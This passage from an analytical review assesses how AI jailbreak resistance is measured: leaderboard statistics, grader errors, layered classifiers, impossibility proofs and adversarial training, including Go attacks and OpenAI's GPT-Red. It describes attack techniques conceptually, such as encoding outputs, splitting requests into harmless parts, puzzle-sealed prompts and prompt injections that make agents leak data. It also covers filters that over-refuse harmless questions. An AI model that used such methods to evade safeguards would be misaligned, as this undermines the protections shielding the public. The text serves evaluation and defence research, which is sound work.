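A thousand failed random draws are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%, which would allow as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks among the more than 100 million possible combinations. These might also be concentrated in certain strategies. FAR.AI spread its draws evenly over 23 basic strategies, or about 43 each, and 43 failures rule out only success rates above about 7% for any one strategy.

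The larger limitation is that the bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those tested. On Gemini, a random attack had a 1.8% chance of being universal, while an expert-built one had a 46% chance. The expert's 500 failures against Fable and Sol are therefore probably more reassuring than the 1,000 random ones. But they came from one person, who chose the attacks in advance and didn't adjust them in response to the models' replies.

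FAR.AI's leaderboard is a fixed test set, although an unusually large one. It excludes every attack that changes in response to the target, including UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running such searches over so many requests would have cost too much. FAR.AI may find no weakness in a model that UK AISI can break, and both results can be correct. FAR.AI tried a list of prepared attacks, while UK AISI let experts keep working until an attack succeeded.

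FAR.AI calls resistance to these attacks a minimal standard and says that a model can meet it and still be insecure. Failure is much more informative, because a single verified universal jailbreak proves that a weakness exists. The attacks here were cheap, mostly based on public methods, and of kinds that other companies already stopped.

### Mistakes in marking

Each of these results depends on somebody deciding which answers count as harmful help. People can read only a small fraction of several hundred thousand answers, so a language model grades them. Its mistakes affect the results for weak and strong safeguards differently.

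To measure the automatic marker's mistakes, FAR.AI's red-teamers marked 600 answers themselves. After they rechecked the disagreements, the marker agreed with them on 89% of the answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that weren't successful jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. In biology it missed 33%.

A false-positive rate of 2.3% barely affects the count of universal jailbreaks, because chance errors will almost never add up to 54 successes out of 72, but it could make a score based on single attempts unreliable. With this marker, a model would have a measured attack success rate of 2.3% even if every attack failed, and that is about the rate for the best models now on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Differences of about a percentage point between leading models mean little unless the marker's error rate is far lower than that.

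Missed jailbreaks matter more for the 75% threshold. If the marker missed 23.6% of successes at random, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76% and only just pass. In biology, the same attack would score 67% and fail. Marking errors could therefore explain the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok and Gemini.

The other domains suggest that the problem is less severe. The marker missed 27% of successes in explosives, so even a perfect attack would score only 73%, yet random search found universal jailbreaks there for both models. The marker must therefore detect successes from strong attacks more reliably than the average success. A simpler explanation for the biology results is that both companies seem to have put their strongest filters there. When the team sent plain biological requests, Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of them before the model wrote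 anything, and Grok's blocked at least 80%.

FAR.AI argues that marking errors don't affect the comparison between models, because the error rates were similar. But it could compare the rates of missed jailbreaks only for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. None of the 100 answers sampled from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real jailbreak, so the sample doesn't show how well the marker would recognise a successful attack on a Claude or GPT model. Still, a gap of 385 to zero is much too large for marking errors alone to explain.

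The human markers also made mistakes. They first classed five of the GPT-5.5 answers as successful jailbreaks, then reclassified all five as failures after a second, blind review. That review covered only the 84 answers on which the person and the program had disagreed. Nobody rechecked the answers on which they agreed, and both may have been wrong about some of those, so the corrected error rates are probably a little too low.

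### Whether the answers are any use

FAR.AI's human markers, who weren't specialists in weapons, asked whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to check. A confident, detailed answer can pass that test and still be wrong, so even perfect marking would not show whether the attacker got good advice.

The prepared lists of harmful details have a similar weakness. FAR.AI built them from answers by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with its safeguards broken. If that model misunderstood a question, another model that made the same error could earn full marks. A better answer might also score poorly because it used a different method.

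A jailbreak can also make a model less capable. One disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score on harmless science questions from 74% to 49%. If a jailbreak with that effect got answers to 75% of someone's requests, and the requests were about as hard as those science questions, about 37% of the requests would get correct answers. Without the loss of ability, about 56% would get correct answers.

Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, after the title of a 2025 paper by Nikolić and colleagues. Timm and colleagues accept that it can occur but cite a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, as evidence that it disappears as models become more capable. Plausibly, a stronger model has more ability to spare for reading a disguised request. If the tax does disappear, a test on last year's model may understate what an attacker could get from this year's.

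The jailbreak tax probably doesn't change FAR.AI's ranking, since no plausible loss of accuracy would make Grok's 385 universal jailbreaks equivalent to none. But it does affect what the ranking means for public safety, because the leaderboard measures how easily an attacker can get a model to cooperate, and the harm that follows depends on how useful that cooperation is to the attacker.

### Which system, and on which day

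Testers don't always face the same safeguards, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much this can change a result. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of the model before its release in November 2026. The versions had the same underlying model but different safeguards switched on.

With all the safeguards in place, the system refused every request in a test about evading screening, but an early version of the model rarely refused when the separate biology classifiers were switched off. The classifiers were therefore responsible for nearly all the refusals, which someone testing only the finished product could not have discovered. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings to OpenAI on October 30, four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. The updated model refused every request in the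 test even without the classifiers.

Testing layers separately shows whether a system depends on a single layer, a situation that makes Gleave nervous. The results can also make a system look less safe than it is. A headline that the model "rarely refused" would have been accurate for the stripped version but false for any version a customer could use.

FAR.AI tested the commercial services as customers access them, so its scores are for whole systems. Two systems with the same score may work differently. Fable's service blocked every plain harmful request before the model answered. Sol's blocked nearly all of the biological requests and most of the cyber ones, but hardly any of the chemical ones. The model itself then refused those chemical requests, or a later part of the system caught them. The leaderboard's zeros don't show whether a single new way around Anthropic's first filter might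 expose Fable in all five domains or whether the layers behind it might stop the attack.

Results also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio now repeats its biology test, a set of 542 prompts ranging from harmless to extremely dangerous, at regular intervals. Most models' scores barely moved between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%, probably because the company had adjusted a safeguard.

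### Counting the harmless requests

SecureBio scores models on how many dangerous prompts they refuse and how many harmless ones they answer. FAR.AI's leaderboard has no score for harmless prompts, so a service that refused everything would tie for first place with Fable and Sol. Commercial pressure makes a company unlikely to refuse everything, but it could still improve its position by refusing many more legitimate questions about chemistry, and the leaderboard wouldn't show how many it had refused.

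Reš and colleagues compared AlcaTRAz, the defence that inserts punctuation into prompts, with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta. They scored responses from 0 (no help) to 10 (full help). Llama Guard cut the average score for attacked prompts from 6.65 to 1.30, while AlcaTRAz cut it only to 4.48. But Llama Guard also cut the average for harmless questions from 8.62 to 1.10, so it blocked nearly everything, though the researchers caution that this may be due to how they set it up. AlcaTRAz left the average for harmless questions almost unchanged, at 8.35.

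Reš and colleagues combine safety and usefulness into one score by adding the drop in harmful help to the change in harmless help. AlcaTRAz scores 1.90 and Llama Guard −2.17. They acknowledge that weighting the two equally is a choice. Someone who thought harmful help was more than about 2.3 times as important as harmless help would prefer Llama Guard on the same data, even though Llama Guard would make a chatbot useless. Any single score for safety and usefulness depends on such a judgement, so it is better to see both parts.

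### Old attacks in new tests

AlcaTRAz also shows that researchers are still drawn to fixed test sets. Reš and colleagues trained their defence against 22 types of jailbreak and tested it on the same 22. The harmful requests differed between the two stages, so the defence couldn't simply memorise them, but it was never tested on an unfamiliar type of attack. The language model that marked the final test had also guided the training, so the defence may have learned to score well with that model in particular.

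The drop in the most common score also doesn't show how many attacks still worked well. After the defence was added, 26.9% of attacked prompts still got answers scoring between 8 and 10, down from 49.8%. The attack that held up best, which searches automatically for wording that works, still had a median score of 8. An attacker who knew the defence could run that search again with the defence in place. The researchers didn't test this, an omission they say is common in their field.

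Gray Swan tries to stop developers from preparing for its tests. It keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data, and it collects new attacks through public contests in which participants adapt their attacks to the models. Its scores should therefore stay meaningful for longer than scores on a published list of questions. But outsiders can't inspect the questions to see whether they are realistic or whether the marking is fair.

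They must also trust that the company is independent. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps full editorial control. But it also does private work for AI developers and created 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. The results so far show little sign of favouritism. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection and was the easiest to break in the November contest.

Developers' own comparisons are harder to judge. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges. That may well be true, but FAR.AI's test can't confirm it because Sol already got the best possible result. Detecting any improvement would require stronger attacks.

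Nobody has yet settled which attacks, scores and configurations a good test should include. The Frontier Model Forum has a common method for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, but there is still no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work or to compare them across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI. Until there is, a company can choose the score that suits it, and two companies that both report a 2% success rate may have very different systems.

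## What the impossibility proofs establish

No test can try every attack, so some researchers have turned to mathematical proofs, which cover every safeguard that fits their assumptions, including safeguards that nobody has built yet. Four results bear most directly on jailbreaks. Their assumptions differ widely, and the one with the boldest claim seems to have the weakest proof. The researchers admit many of the limits themselves. Objections below that have no named source come from reasoning about the proofs, not from published criticism.

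### A small chance and a long enough prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the bad source has a small share of the mixture, α. If the bad source would be much more likely than the good one to produce the words in a prompt, that prompt raises the bad source's share, and the model's next sentence is more likely to come from that source.

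The number β measures how different the two sources are. On average, each sentence typical of the bad source adds at least β to the logarithm of its odds, which multiplies the odds by about *e*^β. The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that the sources stay this different however long the prompt gets, and that the bad source behaves badly whatever the prompt. Some prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

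sentences will then make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad source. (Behaviour has a score from −1 to +1, and ε is the gap that remains.)

Suppose β is 5, at the low end of Wolf and colleagues' estimates for Meta's Llama models. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by about 148.

| Sentences in the prompt | Bad source's share, starting at 1 in a billion | Starting at 1 in 100 billion |
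|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33% | 0.003% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.48% |
| 5 | 99% | 42% |
| 6 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

If the developer makes the bad behaviour a hundred times rarer, the attacker needs about one more sentence. Other precautions help a little more. A developer's standing instructions lengthen the prompt the attacker needs, roughly in proportion to their own length, and in a conversation the model's refusals also make the attack harder. But if the developer generates 1,000 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs just 1.4 extra sentences at the same β.

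Wolf and colleagues tried this on a chat version of Llama 2. They couldn't separate a real model into its two sources, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used its text as the prompt. About three sentences of it were enough to make the original model behave badly. They also estimated that β was five times higher in the chat model than in the version without safety training, which led them to conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour both rarer and easier to bring out.

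The experiments tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are a long way from expert help with a weapon. The scoring also covers only the next sentence. The theorem applies to a model with no classifier around it. It relies on prompts full of text typical of the bad source, which is the kind of text that developers train input classifiers to catch. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers isn't a substitute for a classifier, because the system must still show one of them, whereas a classifier can block them all.

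### Codes and harmless parts

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider filters that sit outside the model and judge text by its meaning. They begin with programs, since models can write them. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can always decide what a program will do. If a checker could always tell whether a program would ever do harm, it could also tell whether any harmless calculation finishes. Adding a harmful step to the end of the calculation would create a program that does harm only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can always tell whether a calculation finishes.

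Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because real computers have limited memory and real prompts have limited length. They give a second argument that works for texts of limited length. They assume that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter has access only to the answer, not to the code. For any permitted text, such as a remark about the weather, there is some code that pairs it with a forbidden one. A filter that must never let forbidden content through in any form would therefore have to block everything.

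This holds even if the system permits only two answers, since the user could extract a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. But a 3,000-character text, at eight digits per character, would take 24,000 exchanges, and a company that reviews accounts would have a good chance of noticing.

Glukhov and colleagues say that this result doesn't cover a filter that considers inputs and outputs together, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do. The user normally has to explain the code somewhere in the conversation, so the explanation is usually part of what such a filter checks. Their analysis also leaves out methods that read the model's internal states, such as Google's probes. The argument is also weak because it treats any possible code as a reason to block. A practical filter can weigh probabilities, and a remark about rain in a conversation about a picnic is almost never a secret message.

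The last argument is that a user can assemble something harmful from harmless parts. Someone who wants a malicious program could ask for its functions in separate conversations, and each function might have ordinary uses. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would have no basis for blocking any of these requests. But the user has to know which parts to ask for and how to fit them together. In the extreme case, a user could get a model to print any forbidden text one letter at a time, but only if they already knew the text. The method should therefore help a skilled programmer far more than a novice who wants a biological weapon.

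Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem, using access controls and user monitoring, rather than expect better filters to solve it.

### A filter with less time than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. Its designers can train it by sending the model prompts and observing the answers, but the filter has no access to the model's internals. It must also run much faster than the model. Otherwise, the researchers argue, the developer might as well use the filter instead, and would then need a way to make the filter itself trustworthy.

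The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers proposed in 1996. Sealing a message in a time-lock puzzle is quick, but opening it takes a set amount of computation that extra processors can't speed up. Cryptographers have good candidates for such puzzles, though nobody has proved that they are as hard to open as they seem. If a filter gets 1% of the model's computing time, an attacker could seal a harmful request in a puzzle that takes 10% to open, which the model has time to do but the filter doesn't. The rest of the proof shows how to make the sealed request look exactly like part of an innocent prompt.

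The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and an attacker such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the attacker's harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The attacker needs no more computing power than it takes to write innocent prompts. But the theorem only proves that such a model exists. The model in the proof solves puzzles in its prompts and follows the instructions they contain, and the theorem doesn't show that Claude or Gemini would do this.

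Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had once seemed purely theoretical, but which an attacker used in 2016 to steal over $60 million. This history is a good reason to look for similar behaviour in real models, although it doesn't show how likely the behaviour is.

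Another theorem covers filters that read the answer as well as the prompt. If the harm is hard to recognise from the text, such a filter can fail even when it has more computing time than the model. The paper's example is a business plan that saves money by quietly shutting out certain kinds of customer. But according to the paper, a filter on answers is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are presumably closer to that case than the business plan is, at least when the model writes them in plain language.

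The theorem on prompts also doesn't apply when a developer uses a filter as capable as the model, as Google did when it had Gemini 2.5 Flash check its own requests. Nor does it cover Google's probe, which needs much less compute, because the probe reads the model's activations instead of filtering from outside. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make a model safe purely from the outside. If anything, that supports using probes and refusal training.

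### Gödel and the guardrails

Vassilev (2026) makes the broadest claim, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. According to NIST's announcement, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, some prompt will always get past a finite set of guardrails, and attackers only need to find it.

The argument builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided a procedure can list the rules. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but most strings of that length require a program about as long as the string itself.

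In the preprint, Vassilev models a guardrail as a checker, a procedure that accepts a statement only if it has a valid proof. He considers the statement "every algorithm that outputs *x* is of length > *n*", where *x* is a prompt that the policy forbids. For any *n*, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many algorithms have length *n* or less, and an attacker can create infinitely many forbidden prompts by adding harmless padding to one.

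Suppose a checker could prove the statement for some prompt when *n* is a million bits. A search program could then go through every possible proof until it found one, and print the prompt. That program would need only about 20 bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount for its other instructions. If the fixed amount is well under a million bits, a short program has printed a prompt that no short program can print, which is a contradiction. So for large enough *n*, the checker can never prove the statement.

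So far the argument is sound for an ideal system with prompts of any length. But the unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether the guardrail blocks it. Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow.

Chaitin's argument also applies to a system that blocks every prompt, since no checker can prove how hard its blocked prompts are to print. But nobody can jailbreak such a system, so the existence of unprovable statements isn't enough to show that a jailbreak exists. This objection comes from reading the preprint's proof, not from a published rebuttal.

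Another problem with the version for prompts of limited length is that, in one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker would accept a false statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't prove.

His informal argument about language is more convincing, and it doesn't rely on Gödel. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, in exactly the same words. Any filter that uses only the text has to treat all three alike. If one asker in 1,000 is a thief, the filter must either let the thief through or turn away 999 harmless people.

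### What a useful theorem must demand

A system that refuses everything is safe, so a theorem that no system can be safe is false unless it also requires the system to be useful. Ball and colleagues require that innocent prompts get through. Glukhov and colleagues account for usefulness in their result on codes, where the only perfectly safe filter blocks everything, but Vassilev's theorem does not require the system to be useful.

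*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states the trade-off for agents that write and run programs. It calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. No guardrail can be both when the danger depends on what a program does, by much the same reasoning as Rice's theorem. A list of banned programs can't even be sound, because there are infinitely many ways to write a dangerous program. But a developer can make a guardrail sound by giving up completeness, for instance by letting an agent run only programs from a short approved list.

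Defenders make a similar trade-off in biology when they refuse many harmless questions so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. This doesn't avoid every impossibility result. Refusing all biology questions wouldn't stop the attack that Ball and colleagues describe, because the disguised prompt could appear to be about gardening, and the developer would have to catch the answer instead.

If prompt length is limited, a perfect filter exists in principle, because someone could list every possible prompt and mark each one as allowed or forbidden. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens, so nobody could write the list. Vassilev is right that nobody can test every prompt, but this doesn't mean the rules must have gaps, because one rule can cover an unlimited number of prompts.

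None of the four proofs includes an attacker who can lose his account. This omission matters a lot if he has to search for a prompt that works, but little if his first prompt works, as it would against the model that Ball and colleagues constructed.

### An attack that exists and an attack someone can find

Some string of characters opens every password-protected account, but passwords still protect accounts because finding that string takes so long. A random password of 12 letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, and an attacker who could try a billion a second would need around 100,000 years to try them all. A proof that the right string exists doesn't establish how long it would take to find.

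Even if Vassilev's argument were correct, it wouldn't show how much effort an attack takes, and he stresses that it gives attackers no recipe. Wolf and colleagues come closer, because they show that the prompt can be short and that most long enough samples from the bad source will work. But a short prompt isn't always easy to find, and an attacker who wants expert help with a weapon may have no good stand-in for the bad source. In the theorem on prompt filters, the attack takes little effort, but only against a model that behaves as the theorem requires.

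People who think attackers keep the advantage can fairly conclude from the proofs that a filter outside the model that uses little compute isn't guaranteed to work, and that making a behaviour rare doesn't remove it. But they can't use the proofs to predict that a particular commercial system will be broken. The tests in which attackers broke most defences within about a hundred queries are much better evidence for that.

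The strongest impossibility results don't cover several newer safeguards, which evaluate the question and answer together, monitor the model's activations, and link one conversation to the next. This is encouraging for defenders, but it doesn't show that these safeguards are secure, and none has been proven so.

The proofs fit best with the view that what matters is how much work an attack takes, which Vassilev shares. But people who hold this view should worry about the formula from Wolf and colleagues, in which a hundredfold improvement in a model's behaviour can add as little as one sentence to the attack. They need a proof that every method of finding a jailbreak takes at least a certain amount of work. Cryptographers can give arguments of that kind for many ciphers, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem, but none of these four results establishes such a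 minimum for a language model's safeguards.

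## Whether training on known attacks stops new ones

Developers have no proof to rely on, so they mostly make a model harder to attack by training it on attacks. They collect or generate jailbreaks and prompt injections, then adjust the model until it refuses or ignores them. This usually works on the attacks in the training data. How well it works on other attacks depends a lot on how the developer produced the training attacks and how varied they were.

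### Two ways to train a defence

In the simpler method, the developer trains the model on a fixed list of attacks gathered from red teams, past incidents and published research. A model can do well on such a list by learning superficial features, such as a common opening phrase, and still fall for a reworded attack. The three trained defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 had all learned from examples of attacks.

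The other method is adversarial training, which the two image-classifier defences that held up in 2018 had used. It puts the attacker inside the training loop. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{a \in S} L(\theta, x_i, a)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *x*ᵢ is a training example, and *L* is the loss on that example under attack *a*. *S* is the set of attacks the search can reach. Training on a stored list of attacks replaces the maximum with an average over that list.

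One cycle has four steps:

1. Take a batch of examples.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and search *S* for the most damaging attack on each example.
3. Work out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss on the attacked examples, and move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it.
4. Take a new batch and search again, this time against the changed model.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* gives the third step as a formula, which in the same notation is

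$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \lambda \, \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, x_i, a_i^*)$$

where *B* is the batch, *a*ᵢ* is the worst attack found on example *i*, and λ sets how far the parameters move.

Suppose 60% of role-play attacks succeed against a model, as do 30% of attacks in rare languages and 50% of attacks hidden in images, and the search can produce only text. The search starts with role-play, and training cuts that success rate to 10%. Rare languages are now the worst weakness within reach, so the search switches to them, whereas a developer with a stored list of role-play attacks would have kept training against role-play. But because the search can't produce image attacks, the model isn't trained against them, and half of them may still succeed.

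The search for attacks also has to be good, because it can find a damaging attack but miss the worst one. This is a bigger problem for text, where the search is harder.

### Attacks outside the search

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen adversary as one who can use every attack in the set the defender trained on, plus others. The training objective doesn't limit the damage from those other attacks. Training may still give some protection against them, but finding out requires leaving some types of attack out of training and testing on them afterwards.

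In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested whether training image classifiers against one attack protects them from others. They trained some classifiers against the standard attack, which changes every pixel by up to a fixed amount, and then tested them on six other attacks, including warping and artificial fog and snow. A score of 100 means a classifier did about as well against an attack as classifiers trained specifically against it.

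| Largest pixel change in training | Score on the trained attack | Average score on six unseen attacks | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 7.3 | 14.0 | 86.7% |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 | 86.2% |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 83.9% |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 | 74.5% |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 | 70.8% |

Training on small changes tripled the score on unseen attacks. Training on larger changes raised the score on the trained attack but lowered it on the others. A developer who looked only at the trained attack would have chosen the fourth classifier, which was worse than the third on unseen attacks and on ordinary images. When Kang and colleagues trained on an attack that limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, the best average on unseen attacks rose to 50.7.

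### Attacking the activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried to defend against attacks without guessing their form. They searched for changes to the model's activations partway through its computation, rather than changes to its input. If *x* is the input, *f* is the first part of the model, *g* is the rest and δ is the change, ordinary adversarial training attacks *g*(*f*(*x* + δ)), while latent adversarial training attacks *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ).

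Casper and colleagues reason that a model's activations represent ideas more compactly than its inputs do. A small change to the activations may therefore trigger a failure even if nobody knows which input would cause it. Some of the altered activations could never come from a real input, so the model also trains against attacks that nobody could carry out.

Casper and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier, using 18 unseen attacks from a larger version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark. The method improved the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack by 68% more than training on altered inputs did. In most runs, training on altered inputs left the classifier more vulnerable to the unseen attacks than before.

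The advantage was much smaller for text. With a classifier for detecting descriptions of injuries, the improvement against unseen attacks written by people was only 1.1% larger. Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, and they found the method sensitive to the choice of layer.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that later researchers adapted the method to language models by aiming the alterations at particular harmful behaviours. According to *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), most of these methods rely on a narrow set of harmful answers chosen in advance, so the model keeps training on similar failures. The developer therefore still has to guess what an attack will produce, though not how it will be worded. The paper proposes a version without fixed targets and reports that it covers a wider range of behaviour.

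A November 2026 test on jailbreaks was more encouraging. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that strengthens or weakens selected attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words influence the next one. The designers trained the defence on three types of harmful example together, then on each type alone.

| Harmful examples in training | Average share of attacks rejected |
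|---|---|
| All three types | 96.6% |
| Plain harmful requests only | 96.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by people only | 98.3% |
| Jailbreaks optimised by a program only | 97.2% |

The version trained only on plain requests had no jailbreaks among its harmful examples, yet it did almost as well as the version trained on everything. Perhaps the defence learned to recognise the harmful request and ignore the wording around it. If so, the jailbreaks weren't entirely new to it, since they contained the same sort of request. Requests in code, or split into harmless-looking parts, would be a harder test. One type of attack could also do much better than the average. The jailbreaks tested were all of existing types.

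### The blind spot in Go programs

The fullest experiment with newly trained attackers used the board game Go, in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but an earlier team had trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones that it wrongly treats as safe, then captures the ring. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

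Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The attackers could query the defending program's network without limit but couldn't see its parameters.

KataGo's developer had already tried something close to a stored list. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, began from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. The new KataGo never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the new KataGo, after which the attacker won 92% of games. The extra training took 8% of the computing used for the defence, and the attacker's new strategy was only a slight variation on the old one.

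The researchers next trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the defender partly on games against the latest attacker, and then trained the attacker against the improved defender. The defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had just trained on, and it still beat the attackers from earlier rounds.

The last defence involved no training on attacks. It replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the whole board differently, to test whether the old design had caused the blind spot. Apparently it hadn't, since the new program lost 78% of its games to an attacker retrained against it. It also lost 2.5% to the original attacker, which had never played it.

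The table shows how attackers did against the two defences that involved training on attacks. A Go program examines possible continuations before it moves, and the more it examines, the harder it is to beat. KataGo plays at a superhuman level after examining only about 64.

| Defence | New attacker | Defender's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
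|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions | One that found a different trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds | The attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | One trained separately | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Under 5% |

The nine rounds helped somewhat. With a search of 4,096, the undefended KataGo lost 97% of its games to the original attacker, while the defended version lost 4% to the separately trained attacker. But an attacker with more training still won 42% of its games against the defended version, even when the defender searched sixteen times as much.

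The shares in the last column compare the attacker's training with all the training the defender ever had, apparently including learning to play Go. Within the nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Once an attack is known, defending against that exact attack takes little computing. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, if researchers can find ways to generate varied attacks with less computing.

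Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size or different stones inside. A human player would see them as the same attack and find them all about equally easy to handle. The program had trained on many examples without learning the general idea, so the variations still worked against it.

### How far the Go results carry over

The Go experiments give good reason to distrust any result that tests a defence only against the attacker it trained on. The nine-round defender did very well on that test but lost most of its games, at a moderate level of search, to an attacker trained from a different starting point. A language model could easily have the same problem, especially since Go should be easier to defend. The rules of Go limit each move, everyone agrees on who won, and the program doesn't also have to answer harmless requests from users.

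Other differences favour the defender of a language model. The Go attackers could play as many training games as they needed, while someone attacking a commercial service may lose their account after a few failed attempts. A company can also put an independent classifier behind its model, whereas a Go program's only defence is the same network that made the mistake.

KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this is why it never learned to deal with rings. Language models learn from very varied human writing, and they may already have a fairly general idea of what makes a request harmful. The AttentionSwitch result would fit that explanation. The Go win rates therefore don't indicate how often a jailbreak would work.

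### GPT-Red

OpenAI has tried training an attacker and defenders together on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that began as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it with roughly as much computing as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent commercial models.

In each training episode, GPT-Red received a goal, such as making an agent leak private data, and one piece of content it could alter, such as an email or a web page. It could test drafts on the defending model and revise them based on the results. After GPT-Red submitted its final attack, the defender continued its task and came across the altered content. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack worked, and the defender earned one if it resisted the attack and finished its task. Both models then learned from the result. To keep the attacks realistic, automatic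 checks rejected any that altered something a real outsider couldn't reach.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a few strategies, much as the Go attackers kept using the ring. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. Some attacks that an early version found for one model failed on others, which suggests that it was adapting to each target.

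Wallace and colleagues also compared three attackers in a smaller experiment: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test and revise its drafts, and a model that kept learning as the defender improved. On tests kept out of training, the defender improved fastest and became most resistant when its attacker kept learning. This is the most direct evidence from a language model that it helps to keep training the attacker as the defender improves. The experiment covered only "direct" prompt injection, OpenAI's term for attempts by the user to override instructions from the developer or OpenAI.

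GPT-Red could also break systems it hadn't trained on. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports a test based on the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Much of that gap probably came from being able to test draft attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched people when it had one attempt and no access to the target, and did much better when it could query the target first.

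OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. This last stage seems closer to training on a stored list of attacks, though the attacker that produced the list had learned in the loop. OpenAI tested the trained model in several ways.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections by GPT-Red | The tasks | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red attacking in the competition's scenarios | The scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
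| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and withheld sets of tasks | The attacks or the tasks, including all agentic coding | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Attacks by people in the competition | The attacks and the scenarios | Resisted all of them |

OpenAI made all of these measurements on its own models with its own attacker. It also reports that the training didn't reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more harmless requests.

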